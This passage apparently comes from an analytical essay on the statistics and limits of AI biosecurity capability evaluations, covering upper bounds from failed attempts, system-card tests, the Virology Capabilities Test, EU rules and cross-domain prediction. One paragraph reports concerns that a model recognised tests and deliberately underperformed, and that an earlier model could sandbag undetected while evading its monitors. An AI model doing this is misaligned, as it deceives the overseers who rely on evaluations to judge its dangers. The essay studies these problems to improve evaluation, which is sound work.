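q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 60, this gives 4.9%.

With several channels, the evaluator has several chances of being wrong. The simplest correction divides the 5% error allowance by the number of channels. For five channels with 60 attempts each,

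q = 1 − 0.01^(1/60)

or about 7.4% for each channel. To bring all five limits down to 5%, the evaluator needs 90 attempts per channel, compared with 59 if there were only one. These figures cover only the channels, prompts and tools in the test. If a sixth channel exists, or someone finds a better prompt, 300 failures elsewhere put no statistical limit on what will happen there.

The attempts also have to be independent, and repeated runs on the same problem usually aren't. If an evaluator runs six problems ten times each, and all ten runs on a problem always succeed or fail together, the 60 runs contain only six pieces of information and the limit rises from 4.9% to 39%. For intermediate cases, a standard approximation for the effective number of attempts is

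n′ = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of runs per problem and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs per problem and a correlation of 0.2, 60 runs count as about 21, and the limit is about 13%.

A judge that misses successes raises the limit further. If it recognises only 80% of them, the 4.9% limit applies only to recognised successes, and the limit on real ones is 6.1%.

Even a correct limit of 4.9% on the success rate may not be reassuring, because someone misusing the model can try more than once. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would include at least one success 92% of the time. If the user can tell which attempt worked, the evaluator needs a much lower limit. To keep the chance of any success in 50 attempts below 5%, the rate per attempt must be below about 0.1%, and showing that takes about 2,900 failures in a row.

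### OpenAI's and SecureBio's tests in late 2026

In a system card, a developer reports its tests of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes separate biological tests for two levels of danger, High and Critical. In April 2025, OpenAI defined a model at the High level as one that could help people with basic training create known threats. A model at the Critical level could help an expert develop a new threat, or could complete the whole process through connected equipment without people.

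*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI therefore can't argue that the models lack the dangerous abilities covered by that threshold, and relies on safeguards instead. It still has to argue inability to justify not rating them Critical.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's descriptions of four assessments. The third column gives the main form the model works in.

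| Assessment | Task | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe | Estimate how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis | Text |
| EUREKA-Bench | Invent and implement methods for predicting, for example, protein stability | Code |
| Sequitur Research's laboratory test | Plan and carry out several weeks of simulated work on harmless organisms | Simulated instruments |
| Expert red-teaming | Come up with new biological threats | Text |

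Bio-Probe controls well for contamination because its 21 experimental results came from seven academics who had not published them. But with only 21 results, if a model predicted 60% correctly, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way. EUREKA-Bench grades the accuracy and the novelty of a method separately, so evaluators can distinguish a model that applies a familiar method well from one that invents something.

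The laboratory test comes closest to the second part of OpenAI's Critical definition. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no help once the run had started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which is right for an upper limit because a model that fails there would probably do worse in a garage. However, OpenAI states that it has no indicative threshold yet for a concerning result, so no score on this test can complete an inability argument. A simulation may also leave out things that matter in a real laboratory, such as how a spoiled sample looks or smells.

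For the red-teaming, two experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new threats from a "railfree" version of GPT-6.2 Astra, one without biological safeguards. They reported that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is the clearest claim of inability among the four, but its conditions are narrow. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone at an early stage without specialised knowledge. The Critical definition concerns help for an expert, who could supply half of an idea and ask the model to complete it. The exercise is therefore evidence of a limit only for novices using simple prompts, and OpenAI would need a different exercise to test for one with experts.

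#### Refusal and inability

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how easily an evaluator could mistake refusal for inability. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared an underlying model but had different safeguards. One test measures whether an agent can evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Versions with the full safeguards refused every request, while the railfree version scored 69.8%. Someone with access only to the public version would have recorded no successes, however many attempts they made, and could have calculated a very low upper limit on the model's success rate.

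A version with the biological filters turned off, which should have relied on the model's own refusals, at first refused only 2.1% of these requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Developers can change a model's refusals within days, in either direction, so refusals are poor evidence of what the model can do.

A model might also fail on purpose. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower on the High-level biological tests and slightly higher on the Critical ones, and worries that the model recognised the tests or held back. The worry has some basis. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. Neither finding shows that GPT-6.2 Astra withheld anything in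 biology. But the formula for the upper limit assumes that the model was trying whenever it failed, and fine-tuning on correct demonstrations tests that assumption better than reading the model's reasoning does.

#### Which channels the tests reach

Apart from refusals, SecureBio tested knowledge and reasoning with five sets of difficult questions, and agentic ability with two longer tasks. In one of the agent tasks, ReproBAIT, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. The railfree version scored 77.9% to 106.6% on these rebuilds, exceeding the published baseline in some cases. A language model that can't predict some property of a molecule may be able to build a specialised model that can, so an evaluator who tests only its direct answers will miss this indirect channel.

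SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that an earlier OpenAI model also excelled at running protein-design workflows. Such tests cover protein design with other people's specialised software. Designing proteins through the model's own reasoning and code needs a separate test, because GPT-6.2 has since designed working protein shapes that way.

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's series of models for biological research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests in its safety evaluations. Four concern laboratory protocols, virology and general knowledge of biological risks. The others ask for predictions or analysis closer to the molecules themselves:

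- whether altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, can still package DNA
- how well variants of the human protein SHP2 function
- the entry of coronaviruses into cells through the receptor ACE2
- how plasmids (small loops of DNA) and the viruses that infect bacteria evolve together

This is broader than a set of text questions, and it covers some of the most important modalities in which models have had little or no training. But a model's success or failure on SHP2 is weak evidence of how it would perform on other proteins unless the evaluator knows how much the model had read about SHP2.

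OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions that OpenAI did not train the model specifically on virology. OpenAI was right to test its virology ability anyway. Rosalind-5.5 started from GPT-5.5, a general model that had already learned a great deal about biology, so it could still have been capable in virology without special training.

OpenAI also runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound, according to its *GPT-5.6* (2026). This addresses one of the main causes of low scores. High effort is necessary for such a bound, but it only raises the budget within the channels tested and doesn't cover the channels left out.

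### The Virology Capabilities Test and its pictures

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the main public example of a dangerous-capability test with images. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, written by people who have a doctorate in virology or are studying for one. Many depend on tacit knowledge that people pick up in the lab and seldom write down.

The talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* reports that GPT-4o already matched the median expert on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for the experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did about equally well. Nobody can argue that models like these lack the knowledge to troubleshoot virology experiments.

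An inability argument would need low scores, so it matters whether the high scores are inflated. The models may have exploited shortcuts in the questions, for example. SecureBio has written a second version, VCT-v2, that is more resistant to shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that too. Unless the new questions are easier in other ways, shortcuts explain little of the original score.

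Refusals could also bias the score, because SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the calculation. Suppose a model refuses 40 of the 322 questions and gets 172 of the other 282 right, for a score of 61%. Had it answered all 322, its score could have been anywhere from 53% (all 40 wrong) to 66% (all 40 right). The four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra had different safeguards but all scored between about 59% and 62%, so refusals probably made little difference.

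It is less clear how much the pictures contribute. SecureBio reported separate scores for GPT-5.5 on the full set of questions and on a text-only subset, but any gap between them doesn't measure the value of the images, because the two sets contain different questions. The evaluator would need a blind baseline, in which the model answers the picture questions without the pictures. For a text-only model, it would be even more useful to ask the same questions with a description of each picture written by an untrained person. If the model did nearly as well with descriptions, its lack of image input would offer almost no protection.

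Changes to a test can also change which channels it covers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 lists a test called "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology". The card for GPT-Rosalind-6 lists "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting", a name that describes the answer format but doesn't indicate whether the questions include images. A system card should state whether they do, because readers can't infer it from the score.

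According to the talk, VCT is also limited because each question is a single exchange. A person with a failing experiment would try the first suggestion, report what happened, and ask again. A weaker model that failed VCT might succeed in a longer conversation, so its failure can't establish an upper limit on its ability.

### What European rules ask for

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most advanced models to use state-of-the-art elicitation to reduce the risk that evaluators miss an ability or that the model hides one. It also asks that the elicitation effort match what realistic misusers could achieve, and that the test conditions match the model's expected use, including its tools.

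A developer could work hard to elicit a model's answers to written questions and still not test the channel that a misuser would choose, such as an added image encoder. A regulator could find such gaps more easily if the developer listed the channels it considered and gave a reason for each one it left out.

European rules also use modality to decide which models count as general-purpose. In guidelines from the same month, the European Commission gave an indicative rule that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. A model that meets this rule can still fall outside the definition if it does only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

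The rule works reasonably well for finding general models, since a model that writes fluent text can usually do many things. But it is a poor guide to which dangers to test for. GPT-6.2 can work on protein design through text and code, so a regulator who looked only for risks from the text itself would overlook the risk of dangerous molecules. The rule could also miss a large model that outputs only protein sequences or motor commands, however capable it was in that domain.

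### The cost of testing every channel

An obvious objection to the channel-by-channel procedure is that no evaluator has the resources for it. Six encodings, four sets of tools and three budgets make 72 combinations. To establish an upper bound of 5% on the success rate in all of them jointly, an evaluator would need 142 attempts for each, or 10,224 in total. Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November. It had access to GPT-5.5 for only about a week.

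The evaluator can reduce the number of attempts by running most of them at the largest budget, since a model that can solve a task with a small budget can normally also solve it with a large one. That leaves 24 combinations with 121 attempts each, or 2,904 attempts in total. Testing can also stop early if the model has a confirmed success that meets the threshold, because the evaluator can then no longer argue that the ability is absent.

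If evaluators could estimate a model's ability in one domain from its performance in another, a few simple tests might replace many demanding ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this idea for science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, but not for any sensory modality.

The researchers gave a judge, itself a language model, pairs of transcripts in which two models had correctly solved the same easy problem. The judge chose the transcript that seemed to come from the more capable model. From many such choices, and the known abilities of older models, the researchers predicted how newer models would do on harder problems. They measured ability on a scale from item response theory, a method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty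 b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.

Within a domain, the judge's predictions were good. Over 16 newer models, their average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the assumption that each new model was only as good as the average older one. Between domains, the direction mattered:

| Transcripts from | Ability predicted | Squared error | Error without transcripts |
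|---|---|---|---|
| Coding or cybersecurity | Mathematics or science | 0.08–0.31 | 0.65–1.32 |
| Coding | Cybersecurity | 0.33 | 1.39 |
| Cybersecurity | Coding | 0.35 | 2.14 |
| Science | Coding | 1.59 | 2.14 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 2.52 | 2.14 |

Transcripts of coding and hacking predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as transcripts from those subjects did. Predictions of coding and hacking ability from mathematics and science transcripts were not significantly better than predictions made without transcripts. Coding and hacking tasks require a model to use tools and respond to what happens, which may reveal more about its general ability than a written solution does.

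These errors imply very different safety margins. If a model is predicted to have a 5% chance of solving a dangerous task, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a squared error of 0.31 puts the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate at about 12%. The limit rises to about 30% with the error for predicting coding from science and about 42% with the error for predicting coding from mathematics, and limits that high can seldom replace a direct test.

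Errors may also all be in the same direction. When reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, arrived in early 2025, judges from before that change underestimated five of them in mathematics by 2.1 to 3.0 units. With errors of that size, a task with a predicted success rate of 5% would have a real rate of 30% to 51%. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only about halved the average squared error. A new modality could cause a similar break, because the older models used for calibration would never have worked in it.

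The judges' standards are another weakness. In one worked example, a judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer to a physics question because its derivation was fuller, but didn't notice that the derivation contained a false statement. Reading more transcripts doesn't necessarily help, since predictions in at least two of the tests got worse as the judges read more.

The method also saves less work for untrained modalities because it requires direct measurements of the ability being predicted. Predicting coding ability from science transcripts still required measurements of the older models' coding ability. If nobody has measured how well any model diagnoses cultures from written descriptions, an evaluator has nothing to calibrate against. Someone has to test this directly on several models, including strong ones, since *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* found that predictions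 worsened most when the strongest reference models were missing.

Evidence from sound and vision gives little reason to expect better results there. Across eight models, knowledge of sound in text only loosely predicted performance with recordings, and GPT-4 could use code to draw objects that it could barely recognise. Prediction is still useful for deciding where to spend a limited budget. An evaluator could start with tasks that involve tools and feedback, which transferred best between domains, and put the most attempts into the channels where the predicted success rate, plus its margin, comes closest to the threshold. They could leave channels with low predictions until later, but should list any they don't reach as untested.
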